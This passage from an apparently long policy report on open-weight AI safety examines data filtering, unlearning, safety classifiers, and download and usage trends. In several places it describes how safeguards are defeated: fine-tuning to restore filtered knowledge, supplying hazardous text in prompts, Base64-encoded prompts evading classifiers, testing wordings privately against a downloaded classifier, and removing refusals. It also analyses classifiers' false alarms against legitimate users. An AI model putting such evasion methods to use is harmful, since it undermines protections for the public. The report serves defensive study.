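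O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount, even in biology. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimated that such an attack takes perhaps tens of dollars and a few minutes. O'Brien and colleagues placed more hope in the difficulty of obtaining the text. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of dangerous documents would take more expertise to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

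The more serious weakness is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular scientific abstract but would struggle to answer without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject, stopped them from using the abstract. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text could defeat every combination of defences. A model with a search tool supplies such text itself, because the pages it finds go into its prompt.

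How much this matters depends on how much the model helps an attacker who can already get the information. The original paper argued in a footnote that such an attacker would gain little, since a person with a search tool can read the documents without help. O'Brien (2026) no longer accepts this, because he already knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An agent that can follow a difficult protocol it has just read could help an attacker in the same way. But human experts are better than outsiders at finding answers in their own field, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may likewise search badly and misread what it finds. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

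The researchers' public statements have become more cautious. When the work came out, Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim was too strong, because the model's scores rose with fine-tuning. O'Brien now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and says filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

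### Finer filters and active suppression

Later experiments have tried to remove knowledge more precisely. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a page with one medical sentence loses only that sentence. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the unwanted subject and biology as the related subject to keep.

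The benefit grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. A document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. An attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore its medical ability as to restore that of a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method.

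The researchers also found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows almost nothing about. After refusal training on health questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as it refused health questions. A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge and still refuse sensibly therefore has some reason to prefer token filtering.

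In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
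|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by three in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, with very little effect on general text prediction and some loss of performance in biology. This trend would be important if it continued in much larger models, but nobody knows whether it does, and Glarou and Jaggi call the absolute amounts small. The attacker needed 2.09 million tokens for the largest model, or about 300 research papers at roughly 7,000 tokens each, compared with about 14 papers for document filtering alone.

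These numbers seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering held up against 300 million tokens. This is probably partly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a model needed to predict medical text as well as its unfiltered counterpart. A model can make much of that progress by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about particular facts, which presumably take longer to learn. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed. The figure of 300 million tokens comes from one experiment and is not a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

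### Filtering in a very large model

Moonshot has applied filtering at a far larger scale. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

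The reduction is modest, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so the filter removed less capability than the new version had gained. Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter than biology, because much of what makes a model good at breaking into software also makes it good at writing software, and Moonshot wanted to keep general coding skill. The two scores also don't measure how the model responds to fine-tuning on security material, much of which is public. O'Brien thought the results "seem pretty weak" and complained that headlines about curbed hacking ability had lost that nuance.

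Results for gpt-oss were discouraging too. Casper and colleagues count OpenAI's check on its reduced biology data as a case where filtering did not work, and suggest that success may depend on details of the method. Developers seldom publish those details, such as how much text they removed, so outsiders cannot easily tell how thorough the filtering was.

### A genome model without human viruses

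Filtering is also the usual precaution for AI models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, to see whether this would restore the ability that filtering had removed. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

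Some of the ability returned. One test measured how well the models could predict which spike protein mutations would help SARS-CoV-2, a virus absent from all of the training data, evade immunity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while the original model and the comparison copy did no better than chance. EVEscape, an existing specialised tool, scored 0.8. In a second test, on predicting the sequences of 12 unfamiliar viruses, the model fine-tuned on human viruses did a little better than the comparison copy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

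An attacker would have done better to use the specialised tool, at least for this task. The study also covered only prediction, not the design of new sequences, and the researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have hurt its performance. The clearest implication is that filtering delays attackers less when the missing data is free to download. *Deep Ignorance* relied partly on the expense of gathering dangerous text, but these viral sequences were publicly available.

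### Problems still unsolved

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer. They fall into five areas.

- **Training data.** Researchers do not know which kinds of harm filtering can prevent, or how to filter well across languages, images and very large datasets. They also cannot predict when a model will piece together a dangerous ability from harmless text.
- **Training methods.** No unlearning method reliably survives tampering. Teaching a model false information about hazardous procedures tends to have side effects, and no tamper-resistant method stops a model from using harmful information in its prompt.
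- **Testing.** The field lacks a standard set of tampering tests, agreement on which modifications a worst-case test should include, an efficient way to find the attacks and defences that matter, and the means to check thousands of published models.
- **Partial release.** Schemes that keep part of a model on the developer's servers, or tie it to particular hardware, are still slow, insecure or impractical.
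- **Tracing.** It is hard to establish which original a modified model came from, what people have done to it and where they use it.

Since the survey appeared in March 2026, some of its suggestions have produced results. One was to try tamper resistance during pre-training, which Glarou and Jaggi did eight months later. The problem of information in the prompt now looks more urgent, because people increasingly use models as agents that look things up. No amount of filtering solves it, since agents need to read documents and act on them to be useful.

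### Users who keep the defaults

Even if an expert can easily remove a model's refusals, they may still affect most people who use it. Many users never alter the model they download, so they keep whatever refusals it came with. Others use the model through a business, such as one that builds a chatbot on gpt-oss, and get whatever refusals the business leaves in place.

It is uncertain how many users keep the default safeguards, and the evidence is indirect. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the original gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month, so many people start with the version that refuses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of models with their safeguards removed, found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. These averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. A few popular models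 account for a large share, since even the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million. Downloads are a poor count of people, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and one download can serve thousands of users, but the figures do show that using these modified models is not rare.

Software developers' choices give a better idea of why people switch from the default models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend stripped models, and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama lets users install it with one command. The number of new applications also began to rise in mid-2025, months before the automated tool increased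 the supply of stripped models. Convenience evidently matters a great deal, which favours a safety-tuned model as long as it is the easiest one to install. However, the same download libraries can make a stripped variant just as easy to install.

The share of users who keep the default safeguards is probably lowest among those whom closed services have refused, so even a reliable figure for all users would not measure it for this group. Someone who downloads gpt-oss to summarise invoices has no reason to look for a version without refusals, but someone refused by ChatGPT and then by gpt-oss does. Hugging Face and Ollama could make the share easier to estimate by publishing downloads of each original model alongside those of its versions with refusals removed, and by showing how the ratio changes for models that refuse more.

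## What do openly published safety classifiers add?

A safety classifier runs separately from the chat model, so it keeps working even if someone has removed the model's refusals. Companies have published such classifiers since 2023, and the newer ones apply whatever rules the operator writes.

### How Llama Guard works

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explained that existing moderation tools were a poor fit for chatbots because they did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a model answers, they enforced fixed rules, and developers could reach them only through another company's interface. Meta's researchers instead fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to classify conversations.

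Each request to Llama Guard contains four things:

- a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is and is not acceptable in each
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's replies
- the conversation
- the format for the answer

Llama Guard labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the codes of any categories violated. In the researchers' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply violates category 3, criminal planning. The operator can also use the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as a score and set the threshold for blocking.

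The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's in-house testers labelled about 14,000 pairs of prompts and replies, but only 89 of the prompts concerned self-harm and 166 concerned weapons. For some training examples, the researchers deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the categories it is given, so an operator can change the rules by editing the list.

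Inan and colleagues scored classifiers from 0 to 1 on how well they find harmful text without flagging harmless text, across all thresholds. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries that neither company had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.588. A classifier tends to do best on its maker's definition of harm, which is a reason to distrust tests designed by the maker.

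Llama Guard 3 covered eight languages, and Meta added training data to reduce false alarms, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Meta reported in *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, which describes a version that handled images, that user prompts were more ambiguous than replies and therefore harder to classify. An attack log pasted into a prompt looks dangerous, while a reply that summarises what the intruder did may not, so a host that checks only replies would probably refuse fewer defenders.

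Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4 as the latest version. It has 12 billion parameters, handles text and images, and runs on a single graphics chip.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a developer's policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* lists situations it suits, including when harms are new or changing, when there are too few examples to train an ordinary classifier, and when a clear explanation matters more than speed. However, OpenAI warned that the written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy supplied.

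In OpenAI's hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger closed model. OpenAI's internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. The company also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than one that reasons from a policy.

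Mistral took a quicker approach with Shieldstral, which it released on 4 August 2026. The operator describes the setting and how strict to be, then asks one yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. Shieldstral produces a single word, and the software computes a score from the strengths of the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

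A classifier score above 0.5 normally counts as a violation. The operator can enforce a different rule by asking the classifier a different question. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) justifies this flexibility on the grounds that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

A classifier needs special training to tell similar rules apart. For *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. A passage might describe kidnapping but no other physical violence. Training on public safety data alone gave an F1 score of 61.1% on rules the model had not seen, and adding the rewritten examples raised it to 84.4%. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and it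 is high only when both are high.

Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, reports that the vast majority of open safety models released to developers in 2026, or added to the collection of ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety tools, are designed around written policies. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, and CoPE-B-S1, described in Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), are newer models that check several rules in one pass.

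This design makes the operator responsible for the rules. *SingGuard* (2026) describes another such classifier and specifies that it may label a risk safe if the policy does not cover it. An operator who forgets to include biological weapons in the policy may therefore get no protection against requests about them.

### How accurate they are

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* compares several open classifiers on public benchmarks. The table shows some of the F1 scores as percentages. Qwen3Guard comes from Alibaba and Nemotron from Nvidia.

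| Test | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Shieldstral (3B) | Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 51.0 | 79.8 | 84.1 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 73.9 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 97.9 | 94.5 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| BeaverTails, replies | 69.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 43.9 | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.1 | 67.3 |

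Mistral found that Shieldstral and the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b tied at 84.9% across all of Mistral's text benchmarks. On a separate test of unfamiliar rules, gpt-oss-safeguard led 94.1% to 91.3%. Mistral chose these tests, but its ToxicChat figure for gpt-oss-safeguard nearly matches the 79.9% OpenAI had reported.

gpt-oss-safeguard also scores close to its rivals in other developers' tests. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), it averaged 81.8 across seven measures, compared with 83.6 for the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard-8B. In *AdaGuard* (2026), it scored 90.5, while a 4-billion-parameter classifier and Google's Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model with no special training for this work, both scored 90.3. A host could therefore get similar accuracy on that test by giving its rules to a good general model, and the main advantage of a small specialised classifier is that it is cheaper to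 run.

*BELLS-O* (2026), an independent comparison, reports how often classifiers detected harmful exchanges, using 100 examples per category. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 97.4% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 98.6% of those about cyberattacks, while Llama Guard 4 caught 77.4% and 86.0%. For self-harm, Llama Guard 4 caught 64.2%, gpt-oss-safeguard 86.5%, and Qwen3Guard on its strict setting 91.0%. These rates don't count harmless exchanges flagged by mistake, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

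It is harder to tell whether a classifier follows the operator's policy or its own training. Ponak points out that a model can do well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the rules, then fail when the rules differ. In its own testing, ROOST found that Shieldstral works better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones. Even the strongest general models do poorly on *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply a supplied policy. On its main measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored only slightly above 52%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored not much higher.

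Disguised text is another weakness. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 classifiers and found them vulnerable to prompts encoded with simple schemes such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits. Mistral also warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on encoded text and very long documents. A security team's attack logs may contain a lot of both.

### Speed and cost

A classifier adds a delay to every message it checks. *RealGuard* (2026) measured average delays of 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds for direct classification with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models that write out their reasoning are much slower. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) report that generative models take seconds per check, which is too slow for live chat. *RealGuard* also tested a compromise in which the model reasons internally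 and reconstructs a written explanation only on request, which takes about a quarter of a second.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Shieldstral fits on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. For hosts that would rather pay for a service, PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists a price of $0.18 per million tokens, so checking a million requests of 500 tokens each would cost about $90.

### Why most flags can be wrong

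Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a host receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 900 harmful requests, misses 100, and flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

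share of flags that are correct = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, f matters far more than r. Halving the false alarms in this example would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to about 15%, while catching every harmful request would raise it only to 9%.

This problem is hard to see in benchmark results because benchmarks contain so many harmful prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a classifier called LR-Guard. On a test called WildJailbreak, 99% of its flags were correct, but it wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts. Both figures can be true because harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones by more than nine to one.

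The next table applies published rates to the same million requests. All the rates except LR-Guard's come from *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which tested defences against jailbreaks people used in practice and checked for false alarms on a separate set of harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests stopped, of 1,000 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
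|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.0% | 0.1% | 540 | 999 | 35% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 49.2% | 2.2% | 492 | 21,978 | 2% |
| GuardrailAgent | 87.5% | 1.6% | 875 | 15,984 | 5% |
| LR-Guard | 96.7% | 9.05% | 967 | 90,410 | 1% |

These projections are rough because real traffic differs from test prompts. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are written to resemble attacks, so LR-Guard would probably raise far fewer false alarms in ordinary use. Still, the table partly reverses the benchmark rankings. Llama Guard 4 has a low F1 score because it misses so much, but its low rate of false alarms might suit a host that wants to avoid refusing legitimate users.

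### What this means for a host that wants refused users

The 1% of false alarms would affect some users more than others. LR-Guard's developers also tested it on XSTest, which checks whether classifiers react to alarming words regardless of context, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process. People who write about malware, poisons or violence for good reasons send many harmless messages containing such words, and are also the users most likely to have left a closed service after a refusal.

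If 20,000 of the million requests come from security professionals and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of them, those requests account for 4,000 of the 9,990 false alarms. The professionals' false-alarm rate is then 20%, compared with about 0.6% for everyone else. It is also higher than the 12.2% of requests that models refused in the student competition Campbell and colleagues studied. A host could therefore advertise a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate and still lose the customers it hoped to attract.

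A host can block fewer harmless requests by sending flagged requests to a slower, more accurate model before blocking anything. Suppose the second model confirms 95% of the harmful requests among the 10,890 flags and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The host would then block 855 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be correct. If each check by the second model takes five seconds of computing, checking only the flags takes 15 hours, while checking everything takes 58 days. However, the second model would wrongly clear 45 harmful requests, and it can't catch the 100 that the first model failed to flag.

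OpenAI uses a similar arrangement internally, with small classifiers selecting content for Safety Reasoner. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid making users wait, and intervenes later if it finds a problem. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) proposes sending only the hard cases to a larger classifier, because a small one handles most inputs reliably. This method can also catch some harmful requests that the small classifier would miss, if the software recognises them as hard.

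The host can also write narrower rules, for example permitting malware analysis and explicit fiction but blocking instructions for making biological weapons. This would suit many refused users better than gpt-oss, which strictly refuses adult content. Before helping with working exploits, the host would still need to verify the user, as OpenAI does in its Daybreak programme.

### Hosts and people who run their own models

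Classifiers mainly protect people who use a model through somebody else's product. A company that offers a chatbot to the public controls the server, so its customers cannot switch the classifier off. The company also has reasons to install one, such as protecting its reputation and vulnerable users. Even if the chatbot uses an open-weight model, a customer who wants to get past the classifier faces much the same obstacle as a customer of a closed service.

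Anyone who runs a model at home can leave the classifier out. Some people will still want one, such as a parent who sets up a chatbot for a child, but a published classifier will not stop a refused user who wants help with an attack and owns a suitable computer. Such a user can also download a classifier, test different wordings in private until one gets through, and then try that wording on a host's service. This works only if the host uses the same classifier with similar rules and no other checks.

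For hosts, a classifier's great advantage is that it works with any model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it. In other tests it refused most openly malicious requests, so the wording of a task probably matters a good deal. A host could keep GLM-5.2's abilities and willingness to help, and use a classifier to block the few kinds of request the host considers too dangerous. The host would not have to wait for a safety-tuned model of equal quality. Chinese developers publish classifiers too. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, which checks both prompts and replies, in September 2025 (Qwen, 2025).

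Openly published safety classifiers give Western developers a cheaper way to make Chinese models safer in use, because developers can improve the safeguards around GLM-5.2 without training and publishing a rival to it. The benefit is limited to hosted services that adopt a classifier, whereas refusals trained into a model also apply to home users who keep the defaults.

Classifiers also add far fewer dangerous capabilities than a new general model does. Outside testers found no risks in Llama Guard beyond those of Llama 2, the model it was built from, although it may produce unsafe text if used as a chatbot. Shieldstral was also built from a small general model, and gpt-oss-safeguard was built from gpt-oss, which was already public.

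Shieldstral can recognise whether a model has refused a request, with an F1 score of 94.6% on XSTest, so an attacker could use it to reward another model for complying during fine-tuning. The added risk is small, because people already remove refusals with simpler methods.

### Who uses them

Most evidence of adoption comes from the makers and their partners. Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its own fine-tuning data and to moderate inputs and outputs in its Vibe product. Zentropi reports that some of the world's largest websites use its CoPE classifiers, but does not name the sites. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with the chat platform Discord, the safety company SafetyKit and ROOST. Ponak mentions a handful of organisations that run fast classifiers and reasoning classifiers at different stages.

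Much of this use is probably ordinary content moderation, in which a platform checks what people post to one another. It doesn't show that hosts put classifiers around the open-weight models they offer.

Hosting and software support also affect which classifiers people use. Microsoft includes Llama Guard 3 in its Azure model catalogue. Mozilla.ai's guardrail toolkit also supports the text versions of Llama Guard 3, but its *llama guard* documentation says the developers left out Llama Guard 4, partly because it needs image-processing software that the toolkit does not include. Mistral does not offer a hosted version of Shieldstral, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so a small company has to run it on its own hardware or a rented server.

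Companies that sell access to GLM, Kimi or DeepSeek models could supply much better evidence by disclosing whether a classifier is on by default, which rules it enforces and how often it blocks a request. Outsiders could then estimate how many users the classifier protects and how many it wrongly turns away.

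## Have safety-tuned releases drawn users away from less safeguarded models?

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are among the most downloaded open-weight models of their size ever published. While they were gaining users, use of Chinese models grew much faster than use of American ones. No public data record users' moves from one model to another, so it is unknown how many people chose gpt-oss over a model with weaker safeguards.

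### Downloads

Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026 in *The ATOM Report*. They counted 79.0 million downloads of OpenAI's models since July 2025, compared with 118.0 million for DeepSeek's. By spring 2026, OpenAI's few models were getting more downloads a month than all of Mistral's combined.

Alibaba's Qwen has far more downloads, with 942.1 million by March 2026. In February alone it had 153.6 million, more than double the combined total for the next eight developers. Much of this comes from small models, which cost little to run and which programmers load repeatedly in automated tests. Comparing models of similar size is therefore fairer, and the table does so using Lambert and Brand's all-time counts from 23 May 2026, in millions.

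| Parameters | Most downloaded American chat model | Most downloaded Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 billion | Llama 3.2 1B: 68.6 | Qwen3-VL 2B: 206.8 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B: 152.4 | Qwen2.5 7B: 133.8 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b: 68.3 | Qwen2.5 14B: 37.6 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B: 21.6 | Qwen3-Next 80B: 15.3 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b: 37.8 | Qwen3 235B: 4.4 |
| Over 250 billion | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.9 | DeepSeek-R1: 24.8 |

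Both gpt-oss models lead their size class, and the larger has more than eight times the downloads of its nearest Chinese rival. It also lasted. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its class at the same age:

relative adoption = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads of model m after t days, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest number in size class b. gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 stayed below 1. The score somewhat overstates gpt-oss's popularity because its size class has few popular models, and the next most popular, from Mistral, had only 6.1 million downloads. Someone who wants a powerful Chinese model would probably choose one from the largest class, where GLM-5 scored 20.2 after a month but only 7.4 after three.

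The newer American releases have been less popular. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, reports 1.25 million downloads for Muse Glimmer, or about 11,000 a day since its August release, whereas gpt-oss-20b averaged about 235,000 a day up to May. For Thinking Machines, the summary gives likes rather than downloads, and likes measure enthusiasm more than use. Inkling-2-Mini, a later Inkling model, received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start for any Western model on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, also released in August, received more than 13,000 in its first month.

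The broader trend went the other way. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads around when OpenAI released gpt-oss, and their lead grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an AI-written analysis of public download records, estimates that Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 29% in September 2025 to 51% a year later. Downloads of Meta's models fell by 19% over that year, while the total nearly tripled.

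Automated and shared downloads distort any download count. Counts also miss use when cloud providers serve models from stored copies or users download them from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Totals also depend on which models are counted. Citing Hugging Face's summer survey of models of every kind, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%. A person whom ChatGPT has refused would rarely find a model with under a billion parameters an adequate replacement, so most of these downloads have little to do with whether safety-tuned models displace less safeguarded ones.

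### Adapted copies

Another measure is how many new models people build from each family. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share fell to 11% from a peak of 44%. Lambert and Brand describe the rest as divided mainly between Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and many smaller developers, and do not mention OpenAI among the leaders. People seem to download OpenAI's gpt-oss a great deal but adapt it comparatively little.

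The Stochastic Parrot also traced copies back to their original models, and estimated that copies uploaded by other accounts made up 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026, compared with 8% of OpenAI's. That 8% includes variants of gpt-oss on Hugging Face with the refusals removed, along with harmless fine-tunes and compressed versions. If the estimate is right, the great majority of tracked downloads of OpenAI's models are of the version that refuses. The estimate does not cover copies from Ollama's library, or users who download the original and remove the refusals themselves.

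Counts of adapted models vary widely with the counting rules. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August, while the Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research gave 151,448. Lambert and Brand leave out copies that only change the file format, and any with five or fewer downloads. Automation is also a growing problem for these counts. In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网科技.

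Even a perfect count would be ambiguous about safety, because a hospital's version of gpt-oss and a version with its refusals removed would each add one to the total. An American name on a model also does not mean that American developers trained its safeguards. 华尔街见闻 reported that in the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones.

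### Hosted use

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, records which models they use. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly token counts for the ten most used open models. Chinese models' share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although the data would not include any Meta model outside the top ten.

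More recent figures suggest the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek became the most requested developer that month, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place.

The safety-tuned releases thus look much weaker in hosted use than in downloads. One likely reason is that gpt-oss runs on a laptop or a single graphics chip, so people can run it themselves, whereas few can run a model the size of DeepSeek's at home. Licences do not seem to be the obstacle. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October, that gpt-oss carries the permissive Apache licence, while Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. A shortage of new models is a better explanation.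 In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, gpt-oss is the last Western entry, followed by GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

OpenRouter's users change models quickly. A new model from the phone maker Xiaomi rose from zero in December 2025 to 27.2% of open-model tokens in January 2026. A strong safety-tuned model could presumably gain share as quickly, and lose it as quickly when a better one appeared.

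OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic that passes through it, which leaves out models run on private machines and companies that buy directly from a developer. Counting tokens also gives heavy users more weight, because one programmer who leaves an agent running overnight can outweigh hundreds of people asking short questions. Users with something to hide have the strongest reason to keep their requests off anybody's server, so the data are probably least informative about the people whose switching matters most for safety.

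### Would a switch change the answers?

Moving a user from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to gpt-oss reduces harm only if gpt-oss refuses more of that user's requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. The table compares their findings with those of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, and with the earlier results for gpt-oss.

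| Tester and model | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights on CAISI's servers, no added filters; 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most of them either way |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Same setup; 10 exploit-development tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Same setup; sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than closed American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
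| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | A limited set of cyber tests, first reported before the weights were due out | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks |
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | Refused none |
| Reflection AI, gpt-oss-120b | Conversations containing harmful requests, about half of them adversarial | Refused or redirected 81.2% on cyberattacks and 78.1% on biological weapons |

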